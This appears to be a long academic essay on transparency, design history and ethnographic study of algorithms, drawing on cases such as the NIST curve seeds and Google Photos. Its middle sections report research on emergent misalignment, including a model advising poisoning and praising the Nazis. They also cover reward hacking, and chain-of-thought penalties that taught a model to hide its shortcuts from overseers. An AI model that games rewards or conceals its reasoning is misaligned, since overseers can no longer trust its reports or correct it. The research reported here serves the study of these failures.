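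For *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Emily Denton and colleagues gathered the main texts about ImageNet's creation and influence and read them closely for what the writers took for granted. Most critics of such collections instead count what is in them, for instance how many faces are dark-skinned. A "genealogy" here is a history of how an arrangement that now seems natural came about, and what its makers had to assume for it to seem natural.

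They found three assumptions behind ImageNet. The first was that more data is better, so the size of the collection was itself a reason to trust it. The second was that a computational procedure can fix the meaning of a picture. ImageNet's team took a noun from WordNet, asked several strangers whether it fit the picture, and counted the answers. This works for "teapot", but WordNet also has thousands of nouns for kinds of people, including slurs and words for moral failings, and no photograph can show that somebody is a failure. The team later judged more than half of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people to be unsafe. The third assumption was that the workers who labelled the pictures were a means of getting the job done quickly, and their work was hardly described as involving judgment.

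The last two help to explain how the offensive labels got in, which counting the pictures would not. The labels came with WordNet, so nobody had to choose them, and the procedure had no step at which somebody asked whether a word should be a visual category.

Outsiders don't need anyone's permission to do a close reading, but they can only read what the makers wrote for an audience. Scientists who describe a project at a conference leave out the budget, the arguments and the shortcuts. Even if a text doesn't mention a doubt, the makers may still have had one.

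### Where the numbers came from

The best test of these methods is a case from cryptography in which the algorithm and its constants were public but the origin of the constants was not.

Much of the web's security depends on elliptic curves, which are equations of the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number, b is a constant, and "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. Computers can combine points on the curve easily, but undoing the calculation takes far too long to be practical, and that is what keeps messages safe. This seems to hold for nearly every value of b. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that somebody could in principle engineer a value of b that weakened the encryption.

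In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of curves that became very widely used. To set each value of b, a program put a 20-byte number called a seed through SHA-1, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose an input to get a particular output. Anyone could repeat this and confirm that the seed led to the curve. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA gave no explanation for them.

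The NSA could still have chosen a weak curve if it had secretly known of a weakness in one curve out of every billion. It could have tried about a billion seeds until one produced a weak curve, then published that seed, and the public calculation would still have checked out.

People had some reason to suspect this, since the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Suspicion of the curves grew after Edward Snowden's revelations about the agency. In September 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied the seeds, and asked where they came from. Solinas answered that they were scrambled versions of a joke. He thought the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule", probably with a counter attached. Bob Reiter, who had written the code, couldn't remember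 the details either. A colleague passed on another version, in which the phrase was "Jerry deserves a raise", Solinas had lost it when his computer was replaced or upgraded, and he had tried every similar phrase he could think of without success.

Solinas died in early 2023. That October, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. He appealed to people who crack passwords, because they are used to guessing forgotten phrases. He warned that memory is fallible and that details of the story might be wrong. But the possibilities he listed all assumed that there was a phrase and differed only in format, such as whether it ended with a full stop, whether a counter was in decimal or binary, and whether there was one round of scrambling or many. Nobody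 found the phrase in three years because it didn't exist.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, which found the answer in under half an hour. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the phrase. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used one of the ordinary random number generators that came with programming tools in the 1990s. It then noticed that in some of the seeds every 32-bit block began with a zero. This would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times, but one common family of generators produces numbers with exactly this pattern.

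Those generators are simple. They keep one 48-bit number and update it at each step:

new number = (25,214,903,917 × old number + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

The program releases only part of this number each time, so Claude first had to recover the whole number from the fragments in the seeds. It could then run the formula backwards, since every number has exactly one predecessor. When the generator starts, it puts the starting value in the first 32 bits and a fixed pattern in the other 16. Claude stepped back until that pattern appeared and read off the starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock in seconds since 1970.

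Valsorda wrote his own program to check this, and *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists its output. The generator produces candidate seeds one after another, and the program tests whether each gives a usable curve.

| Curve | Clock at the start (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Usable seeds passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
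| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |

The recipe could not plausibly have produced all five published seeds by coincidence. A 32-bit clock has about 4 billion possible readings, so even with 10,000 candidates from each, the recipe could produce only about 4 × 10¹³ of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that a wrong recipe would produce even one given published seed is about 3 in 10³⁵.

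It also nearly closes the loophole. Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that relied on a choice among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. If the NSA had been free to pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, it would have had about a billion options. That is just under 2³⁰, or about a trillionth of the number the method needed.

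### Testimony and evidence

Solinas seems to have answered in good faith. He correctly remembered the year and who was involved, but was wrong about the one detail everyone needed. His story was more memorable than the truth, which may be why it lasted. The searchers treated it as a description of the procedure, but it was only fairly weak evidence, since he was recalling a minor task 17 years later. It probably helped that the person who finally asked the question left the story out.

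The clock readings settled the matter because anybody can run the program and get the published numbers, whether or not they trust the NSA, Anthropic or Valsorda. The readings don't reveal anyone's motive, however. Cook concludes that Solinas chose the seeds in good faith, which is likely, but the result shows only that a dishonest person would have had too little freedom to do this kind of harm.

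Some of the design is still unexplained. The program skipped roughly as many usable seeds as NIST and another standards body published. Valsorda and others looked for a rule that would explain this and found none. He suggests that there may have been a bug, or that another part of the program may have used up some of the random numbers. So few seeds were skipped that this matters little for security, but it leaves a gap in the design history that may be permanent.

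One line in a notebook in 1997 would have prevented the mystery, though the harm it did is easy to exaggerate. Valsorda says that practitioners had no serious concerns, and the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that a weakness common enough for the NSA to exploit was unlikely to have escaped everyone else for so long. The doubts were strongest among non-specialists. But Robinson (2026), writing in *A Good Day for Cryptography* for the non-profit that received the prize money, thinks that such doubts weaken the trust that shared infrastructure depends on, and Cook believes that they held back adoption of the curves.

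The same distinction applies to disclosure. When a company writes the "rationale" part of an Annex IV file, it is giving testimony, and it usually has an interest in how the answer sounds. Valsorda observes in his 2023 post that people can make up rational arguments for many different choices, and a compliance department can do so after the engineers have finished. The dated and signed test reports are more like the clock readings. If the lender in Selbst and Barocas's example has kept both versions of its model and the test data, a court's expert can rerun the tests and see whether the racial gap narrowed.

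### Seeing without knowing

Some scholars doubt that even honest disclosure does much good. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency. They mainly object that its supporters assume that seeing inside a system means understanding it, and that understanding it makes it possible to hold somebody responsible. Either assumption can be wrong. An organisation can release so much material that readers miss the important part. A system may change before anyone has finished reading, as X's did. And if nobody has the power to act on what they learn, publication can make the organisation look open without changing anything. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people and institutions that keep it going, than inside it.

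The elliptic curves support the first step of Ananny and Crawford's argument. The seeds were public for 26 years, but seeing them didn't help anyone know why they were there. One more piece of information, of the right kind, ended the confusion. This suggests that outsiders should ask for particular things, such as the origin of a constant or the reason for a threshold, rather than for everything. Advocates of design explanations can also reply that they want the goal, the choice of measure and the test results, and never wanted people to inspect the system's inner workings. What they want comes from the people and institutions that Ananny and Crawford would study.

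The point about power is harder to answer. Under the AI Act, the officials who can demand the Annex XI file can also enforce the rules, so disclosure does come with power. But the public cannot see the file, so people who distrust the officials cannot check how they interpret it.

In *Transparent to Whom?* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue that an algorithm becomes accountable only if it has a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to find fault with it. An organisation can publish an excellent account of its design, but this will have no effect if all its readers are unable or unwilling to judge it.

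Cryptography has an unusually good audience of this kind. Koblitz and Menezes examined the suspicions in print, and the security engineer Steve Weis collected what was known about the seeds. Eleven people besides Valsorda put up money for the bounty, and Valsorda rewrote the program before he paid. Few systems attract that much attention. For example, a town's software for checking benefit claims may affect thousands of people but interest no experts.

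A lack of critics today may be a poor reason to publish nothing, because audiences often form only after there is something to read. ProPublica's reporters had no standing audience for risk scores in Broward County when they obtained the files, and the critics came afterwards. AI models may also make it easier to be a critic, as they did with the seeds. But Claude could solve that problem because NIST had published the seeds in full. A woman whose application a hiring system has rejected could ask the same model for help, but it would have nothing to examine, because the company and the authorities hold the design file.

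## When do designers' intentions fail to explain what a system does?

Even a full and honest account of what a system's makers wanted may not explain what the system does. What they measured may reflect something other than what they cared about, and training can produce behaviour that none of them asked for. The makers may also have wanted different things.

### Predicting cost to find the sick

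Many American hospitals and insurers give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and quicker appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. They can't afford to give it to everyone, so they use commercial software to pick out the patients who need it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined one widely used tool. By industry estimates, such tools sorted about 200 million Americans a year.

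The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict how much their care would cost the next year. It did not use race. The hospital that Obermeyer's team studied automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

Cost is a plausible proxy for need because treating sick people costs money, but it also depends on whether people get treatment. Two patients might be equally ill with diabetes and kidney disease. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work or reach the clinic, and his care costs $10,000. A tool that predicts both costs perfectly will rank her above him, although he may need the extra help more.

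Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, on average, than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the tool tended to score them lower. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer's team calculated that if the hospital had put sicker black patients ahead of healthier white ones, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

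The team found the problem by comparing the scores with medical records, including blood pressure readings and blood tests. Checking the scores against costs, which the tool was built to predict, would not have revealed it, because black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. A new version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

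Defenders of design explanations can reply that they always wanted performance figures as well as statements of purpose. Kroll asks makers to check construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. That answers the objection if someone tests the tool against need and not only against cost. In this case a rough measure of need was available, because the records already listed the patients' illnesses.

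A reasonable requirement can also have consequences that nobody wanted. The makers of COMPAS wanted a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically from the requirement, because the two groups had different arrest rates.

A hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 defendants shows why. In both groups, the police later re-arrest 60% of the people the tool rates high-risk and 20% of those it rates low-risk, so a given rating means the same likelihood of re-arrest in either group.

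| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the police re-arrest | 500 | 300 |
| People the police don't re-arrest | 500 | 700 |
| People the tool rates high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| High-risk people the police don't re-arrest | 300 | 100 |
| False alarms among all those not re-arrested | 60% | 14% |

A designer could know the requirement by heart and not notice the last row until somebody did the sum or ran an audit.

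### Behaviour that nobody chose

The hospital tool predicted what its designers had trained it to predict, but trained models can also acquire behaviour that doesn't correspond to any target. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and his colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI found an example by accident. They took GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the data indicated that the code was insecure.

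Betley's team set out to train GPT-4o to write insecure code, and they succeeded. But the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and when the researchers posed as someone fed up with her husband, it suggested feeding him antifreeze in muffins. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did so. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

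In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on either good or bad answers in programming and eight other fields. The bad answers made the models broadly malicious. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance recommended robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The good answers did not have this effect, so extra training alone was not the cause. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training, and when the team rewarded wrong answers with a higher score instead of giving the model examples to copy.

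Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for educational purposes. These models did not become broadly malicious, though *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they wrote insecure code about as often as the others. So the broad malice depends on the user's stated reason for wanting the code as well as on the code itself.

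*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison and added a test in which the questions came with an educational context. The figures are the share of malicious answers:

| Training data | Ordinary questions | With an educational context |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Insecure code for educational purposes | 0.6% | 7.3% |

The second model seems almost harmless until a tester mentions teaching. *Inoculation Prompting* reports the same change when the only addition was the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", which had no such effect on the original model.

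These rates are hard to compare with the earlier 20% and 5.9% because they depend heavily on the questions asked. In the educational test, most of the malicious answers were about gender roles or what the model would do as ruler of the world. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found the effect uneven. They could partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that its earlier training is part of the explanation.

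Others have found the effect with other kinds of training, but not with all of them. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips on extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. Results are weaker for models that learn to cheat on their training tasks. Wang and colleagues found that such models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports severe misalignment on some tests and little on others.

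Kroll would not accept any of this as an excuse. He rejects the idea that a computer system's behaviour is unforeseeable, like the weather, and says that makers can experiment with a system and constrain it even when they can't predict the details. The evidence partly supports him, since Betley's team found the problem by testing, and Wang and colleagues removed it by training the model on 200 good examples.

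However, the team had to ask the right questions. They first asked for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. A company that tested only whether the model refused dangerous requests could have released it. The team kept testing partly because the model had rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100. Kroll's reply is therefore better at assigning responsibility than at explaining behavior. A company that releases a model without enough testing is to blame for the results, but the company's purpose doesn't explain why training the model to program badly led it to praise the Nazis.

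### History without intention

A system's design history is everything that happened to it while people were building and changing it, including bugs, accidents and borrowed data as well as their intentions. ImageNet's offensive labels came from WordNet without anyone choosing them, and a bug may have caused the NSA's program to skip some usable elliptic-curve seeds.

Google published a clear example in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. A model trained on automatically scored tasks may learn shortcuts that earn the score without doing the work, such as writing a program that prints the answers the test expects. Developers call this reward hacking. In one small training run, which was not part of any product, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written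 reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on that new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of the training run, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

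Google intended the penalty to discourage shortcuts, so somebody who knew only that intention would have misread the 61% fall in talk about them as success. The pattern makes sense only to a person who knows that the penalty was applied to the reasoning. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Examining the finished model would not have been enough to identify the cause, because a different kind of training can produce a similar result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment* reports on a model trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

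Accidents may also affect later models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning) describes accidents of the same kind at Anthropic. It warns that new models could inherit some of the concealment if developers use the affected models to teach them how to reason. Explaining such a model would require knowing its predecessor's history.

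This case supports requiring companies to keep detailed records of how they build their systems. It is more awkward for Loi and his colleagues, because a company could probably publish the goal, measures and test results they ask for without mentioning that a penalty had once gone to the wrong place.

### Whose intention?

The people who make a system may have different purposes for it. A bank's engineers might add a question to a loan form because it improves their predictions, while its managers might like the question because it discourages applicants they don't want. The design file will probably give only the engineers' reason.

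Goals also change during the work. Kroll describes how software teams now often build an early version quickly and then revise it repeatedly, so that the goals emerge from the process. He sees advantages in this, but says that early choices constrain later ones and that teams tend to neglect features that matter only to a few users. There may also be no point at which anyone outside the team confirms what the system is for. Whoever eventually writes down the system's purpose has to choose among several, and will be tempted to choose the one that best fits the finished product.

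Scholars in the tradition of Critical Theory, which examines how power shapes institutions and ideas, raise the more radical objection that design normally works by hiding things. The philosopher Vilém Flusser gave the example of a carpet, whose knots cover the threads that hold it together. Designers also reuse older designs, and with them assumptions that nobody on the current team made or noticed. These critics therefore want outsiders to uncover whose interests a system serves. They don't expect to learn this by examining the mechanism, just as taking a phone apart wouldn't show who profits from it.

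Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, used a program that followed the site's recommendations and recorded which words appeared most often in the video titles. He concluded that YouTube favoured divisive and conspiratorial videos, whereas the company said it recommended what interested each viewer. Critics took his results as evidence that the company was exploiting controversy for clicks.

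Chaslot's results describe what the system promoted, and any motive has to be inferred. A system that maximises viewing time could promote conspiracy videos even if everyone who built it hated them. The critics can answer that a company has little reason to correct a fault that earns it money, so its interests explain why the fault persists, even if they don't explain how it began. This is plausible, but it needs evidence of what the company knew and when. The Facebook memos about the angry face are better evidence of what a company knew, because they record early warnings from staff.

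Kroll agrees with much of this, and he wants reviewers to ask whether the designers were solving the right problem. But he relies on organisations to record their own decisions, and some critics wonder whether a company's ethics team or a hired auditor can question a product when their income depends on it.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

People who argue about design explanations often confuse three claims: that knowing a system's design context is necessary for understanding it, that it is enough, and that it helps.

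Kroll doesn't claim that a system's design history is enough to explain what the system does, and these cases are strong evidence that it isn't. The hospital tool's makers knew exactly what it predicted, and Betley's team had all 6,000 training examples, but neither group foresaw the result.

Whether you need the design context depends on what you want to understand. Obermeyer's team could show that the hospital tool was unfair from its scores and the patients' records. Wang and colleagues could distinguish malicious models from sound ones by the activity of a single internal feature, which they call the "toxic persona", and could suppress the malicious behaviour by turning that feature down. Neither result required knowing what the makers wanted. But Obermeyer's team had to know that the tool predicted cost before they could explain why it was unfair, and a developer whose model hides its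 shortcuts needs the training record to find out why. Design context is therefore often necessary to explain how a behaviour arose, but the relevant part is frequently an event or a data set, regardless of what the makers intended.

Designers' intentions matter more for assigning blame than for explaining what a system does. A company that deliberately trained a model to hide its shortcuts might end up with the same model as a company that did so by accident, but people would rightly judge the two companies differently.

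All the cases support the claim that design context is useful. Once Obermeyer's team knew that the tool predicted cost, they knew what to change. A tester who has seen the training data for the educational model will think to mention a class, and will get malicious answers 7.3% of the time. Without that information, the tester would probably ask ordinary questions and get malicious answers 0.6% of the time.

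## What does it mean to study an algorithm as an ethnographer?

Ethnographers treat any official statement of a system's purpose as another product of the people who work on it. Anthropologists developed ethnography by living in small communities, often in countries their own governments had colonised. A few researchers used it to study scientists, engineers and officials well before anyone applied it to recommendation software.

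In 1972 the American anthropologist Laura Nader complained that her colleagues had studied the poor far more than the powerful. She urged them to "study up" by doing research in the banks, law firms and government agencies whose decisions shape other people's lives. Bruno Latour spent almost two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and in *Laboratory Life* (1979) he and Steve Woolgar described its scientists as if they were an unfamiliar tribe. They traced how a tentative claim about a hormone's structure lost its qualifications as it moved from conversation to draft to published paper, until everyone treated it as fact, a process nobody could have learned about from the final paper.

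Lucy Suchman joined Xerox's Palo Alto research centre (PARC) in 1979, and the centre has had anthropologists on its staff since then, according to MIT Technology Review. Many cognitive scientists then believed that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. The help system on one Xerox photocopier relied on this idea. It worked out a plan for the copying job and displayed the steps one by one. Suchman watched people use it and get lost. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her explanation that the system could detect too little of what people were doing to follow them just by assuming they had a plan. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), contrasted the belief that people act by carrying out plans with the view that plans derive from what people do in particular circumstances. People refer to a plan along the way, but they still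 have to work out how it applies. The same is true of a software specification, because engineers have to decide what it requires in situations its writers didn't expect. In 1989 Suchman started a research group that gave ethnography a firm place in the company, according to Szymanski and Whalen.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in American AI laboratories that made expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment from a set of rules. The engineers told her that their work was writing code, leaving out the meetings, emails and teaching that took up much of their day. Forsythe argued that they made the same omission when they interviewed doctors and other specialists, so their programs contained what the specialists could recite but little of what they did.

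### Hundreds of hands

Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork among people building music recommenders, first set out his case in 2013 in a talk and paper called "Knowing Algorithms". Helmond (2013), in *Notes from #MIT8*, records Seaver's doubts about researchers who tried to understand Google or Facebook by experimenting on the site from outside. These sites keep changing because companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show some users a slightly different version of a page and adopt the change if those users click or buy more. Helmond reports that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, might have 10 million versions at one time.

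If a company runs 23 tests at once, each with two versions, and assigns users to each test independently, there are 2²³ possible combinations, or about 8.4 million. Two researchers who type the same search on the same morning may therefore be studying different versions of the system.

Seaver disagreed with other critics who hoped to get inside the company and read the formula. He argued that there is no "inside" that outsiders could understand without knowing the setting in which people made it. He wants researchers to study the whole algorithmic system, because the algorithm in a textbook is general and stable, whereas the system that a company runs is particular and keeps changing. Kitchin quotes Seaver's description of systems with "hundreds of hands reaching into them", as people with different goals revise different parts at different times, so a leaked copy would show the system only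 as it was on one day.

Programmers have a similar idea, Conway's Law, which is that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it. In one joking version, if four groups build a compiler (the program that converts source code into instructions for the processor), it will work in four stages. The number of stages comes from how the programmers were organised and can't be explained by what a compiler is for.

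In "Algorithms as Culture", a 2017 article, Seaver added that an algorithm is a different thing for different people. He took this idea from the philosopher Annemarie Mol, who observed how a Dutch hospital dealt with hardening of the arteries. In the consulting room the disease was pain that patients felt when walking, while in the pathology laboratory it was a thick vessel wall under a microscope. The two did not always match, and the staff had to work to reconcile them. Mol says each of these practices "enacts" the disease.

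In Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), Seaver borrows the example of a dating website from the researchers Laura Devendorf and Elizabeth Goodman. Suppose a man wrongly believes the site favours people who answer every message, so he replies to everyone. If enough users do the same, replies will no longer be a good sign of interest, and the engineers may give them less weight, in which case the users' mistaken belief will have helped to change the system.

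The dating site example shows that a researcher may need to know what users believed about the code to explain how the code came to be the way it is. It does not support Seaver's stronger conclusion that the engineers and the users are not all working on the same underlying object. At any moment the site runs particular code on particular servers, and the man's belief is wrong because the code does something else.

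Seaver's best-known claim, which is in the article's title, is that algorithms are themselves culture, because they are a collection of human choices and practices. People usually discuss algorithms and culture as two separate things, one of which acts on the other, as when a recommender changes what people listen to. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (Seaver, 2018) argues that this picture also confines anthropologists to a narrow role. In this picture, algorithms are alien invaders and anthropologists defend everything small-scale, warm and human against them, a position Seaver calls the "analog slot". He says anthropologists who accept it treat the engineers as purely rational economic beings, although they would never describe anyone else that way.

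### Brad listens to the radio

Seaver's main example is an engineer called Brad, who worked in a team of six at a music company that Seaver calls Whisper. The team made automatic radio stations. A listener chose a song or an artist, and the software produced an endless list of similar music. Seaver wanted to know how Brad could tell whether it was working, and Brad said he listened to it.

He would change the weight of a feature such as popularity or tempo, enter some songs, and listen to the results. If he liked them, he asked a teammate to listen, then the rest of the team and their manager. Then the new settings went to the whole company, then to small groups of users who did not know they were testing them, and finally to everyone. People could reject the settings at any stage. Brad might decide that a station based on his favourite artist was no good, or the manager might withdraw a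 change because users were listening less.

The resulting code might give popularity a weight of 0.3. A reader could calculate how that affects any song's ranking, but could not tell that 0.4 had also run without errors and had sounded wrong to Brad. A careful team might have recorded that in its version history, but a reader still would not know what sounds wrong to Brad, which depends on the music he knows and the artists he thinks of trying. Seaver noticed something similar at conferences, where engineers picked musicians to show the range of their systems. One might put Britney Spears at one end of a graph and Finnish black metal at the other, a choice that partly reflects how the speaker thinks music varies.

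Brad's taste matters even though users make the final choice, because it limits what they can choose from. Their test only compares the new version with the old one, and they never hear the settings that Brad dropped after ten minutes.

Seaver does not measure how large this effect is. That would require having someone with different tastes do Brad's job and comparing the stations. Seaver's account does establish where human judgment enters the system, and gives researchers good reason to ask which artists the team never tried.

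### The missing gorillas

In the other, more serious example, Jacky Alciné, a black programmer in Brooklyn, found in June 2015 that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a black friend as "gorillas". He complained on Twitter. About two hours later, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, Google manager Yonatan Zunger asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. The label was gone by the next day.

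The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports that two former employees attributed the problem to Google putting too few photographs of black people in the training data and asking too few employees to try the feature before releasing it.

Google's crude remedy was to block certain words. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test on 40,000 pictures in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing. Google confirmed the block. The app still found baboons and orangutans, and it could find capuchin monkeys if the user typed only "capuchin". When the New York Times ran a test five years later, searches for baboons and orangutans also failed. Google said it had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit did not outweigh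 the risk of harm.

In this story, the same app behaved differently from one day to the next because people had met and decided something. Seaver argues that anyone who thinks of the algorithm as autonomous can't make sense of this, and he even says that there are human decisions behind every algorithmic one. Someone reading the code after the repair might have found a list of forbidden words, but wouldn't have learned from it why Google considered the list an acceptable solution, or why the company kept it for at least eight years and made it longer.

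The case supports Seaver's view of what to study more than it supports fieldwork as the way to study it. Journalists learned about the training data, the testers and the forbidden words by running searches and talking to people, without spending months in Google's offices.

An ethnographer on the Photos team that spring might have found out more about the testing. Alciné and others blamed a lack of diversity among the programmers and testers as well as in the data, while the former employees mentioned only that there were too few testers. These explanations differ, because a hundred more testers whose families and friends were nearly all white could easily have missed the fault too. To choose between them, one would need to know who the testers were and whose pictures they used. Testing could catch such faults. A person who worked at Google told the New York Times that staff later found in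 internal tests that a home-security camera mistook some black people for animals, and corrected this before customers had the feature.

The app has kept changing. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google added a search based on its Gemini models to the app and then, because users disliked it, promised a simple way to switch back to the old search.

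### Who decides what the word means?

Paul Dourish, in *Algorithms and their others* (2016), thinks that social scientists should take more notice of what computer scientists mean by "algorithm", which is an abstract description of a procedure that programmers can turn into code in many different languages. Brad's ears and Google's list of forbidden words are not part of an algorithm in this sense. Neither is most of a program, including the code that opens files, checks for errors and keeps a log.

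The algorithm may not be in one place. When two computers exchange data over the internet, they follow a procedure that slows them down if the lines are congested. The procedure governs both machines at once, but they probably run different code by different programmers, some of it secret, so nobody could point to the algorithm in either machine.

Dourish has two reasons for respecting the technical meaning of "algorithm". The first is that the word belongs to a particular community, and ethnographers are supposed to learn how a community uses its words before using them for their own purposes. Among technical people, "I do algorithms" means something different from "I'm a data scientist". The second reason is political, since critics who invent their own meaning for the word are unlikely to persuade the people who build these systems.

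The narrow meaning of "algorithm" can also make an explanation clearer. Countries that no longer explode nuclear weapons test new designs in computer simulations. A faster computer running the same algorithm makes larger simulations practical, so engineers can consider weapons they could not have tested before. Someone who called the whole arrangement "the algorithm" would find it hard to say what had changed.

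Dourish also discusses Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement. Its supporters expected it to appear among Twitter's trending topics, and when it never did, some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied this but couldn't explain the result either. They understood the algorithm in the narrow sense, since they knew how it weighed different features of a tweet, but its output also depended on what millions of people were posting from minute to minute.

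Seaver does not limit himself to this usage. He told Social Science Space that his starting definition of an algorithm is "whatever someone says it is". He thinks arguments about definitions are often a way to exclude outsiders. An engineer can use the word loosely among colleagues without objection, but if an anthropologist does so, the engineers may conclude that she doesn't know what she is talking about. Technical experts also have far more prestige than anthropologists, so their definition tends to win. Seaver mentions Forsythe's work as a sign that this inequality is not new.

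This is a good answer to Dourish's first reason. If engineers use the word in both ways, an ethnographer who follows them has no reason to prefer the strict one. Usage probably varies from place to place. The Moscow data scientists in *Algorithms and Automation* (Lowrie, 2018) said they were interested in "scientific questions" about the nature of algorithms, which sounds much closer to the textbook than anything Brad did.

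An analyst who keeps to the technical meaning of "algorithm" may leave out what matters most. A computer scientist could say that the algorithm for counting ghost estates is the same whether the threshold is 30% or 50%, but the threshold affects how many estates the algorithm counts. Similarly, a company could truthfully say that nothing was wrong with its algorithm even though its training data was full of gaps. Dourish recognises this danger and wants researchers to study algorithms together with the data and machines they depend on.

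Seaver's looser meaning makes it harder to tell what people disagree about. One researcher may use "Facebook's algorithm" to mean a ranking formula and another to mean several thousand employees and their habits, and a reader can't compare their findings without working out which meaning each one uses. An engineer can also dismiss a complaint about a biased algorithm by replying that the formula is fine. And if an algorithm is whatever someone says it is, nobody can be mistaken about one. Seaver calls some users' ideas about the dating site technically wrong, so he must sometimes rely on a stricter meaning.

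Tarleton Gillespie, in Culture Digitally's *Algorithm* (2014), asks scholars to notice which meaning of "algorithm" they are using, without insisting on a single one. They can do this easily by saying "algorithm" for the procedure and "algorithmic system" for the whole system that includes it. Engineers can then keep their usual meaning of "algorithm", and critics can say that a system failed even though its algorithm did what its designers specified. Seaver often uses the terms this way. *Democratic Algorithms* (2024), which asks whether a broadcaster could build democratic values into its recommendations, also treats algorithms as parts of larger social and technical systems and warns against losing sight of the technology. Using two terms resolves most of the disagreement, but researchers still have to decide where a system ends.

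### Culture or ecology

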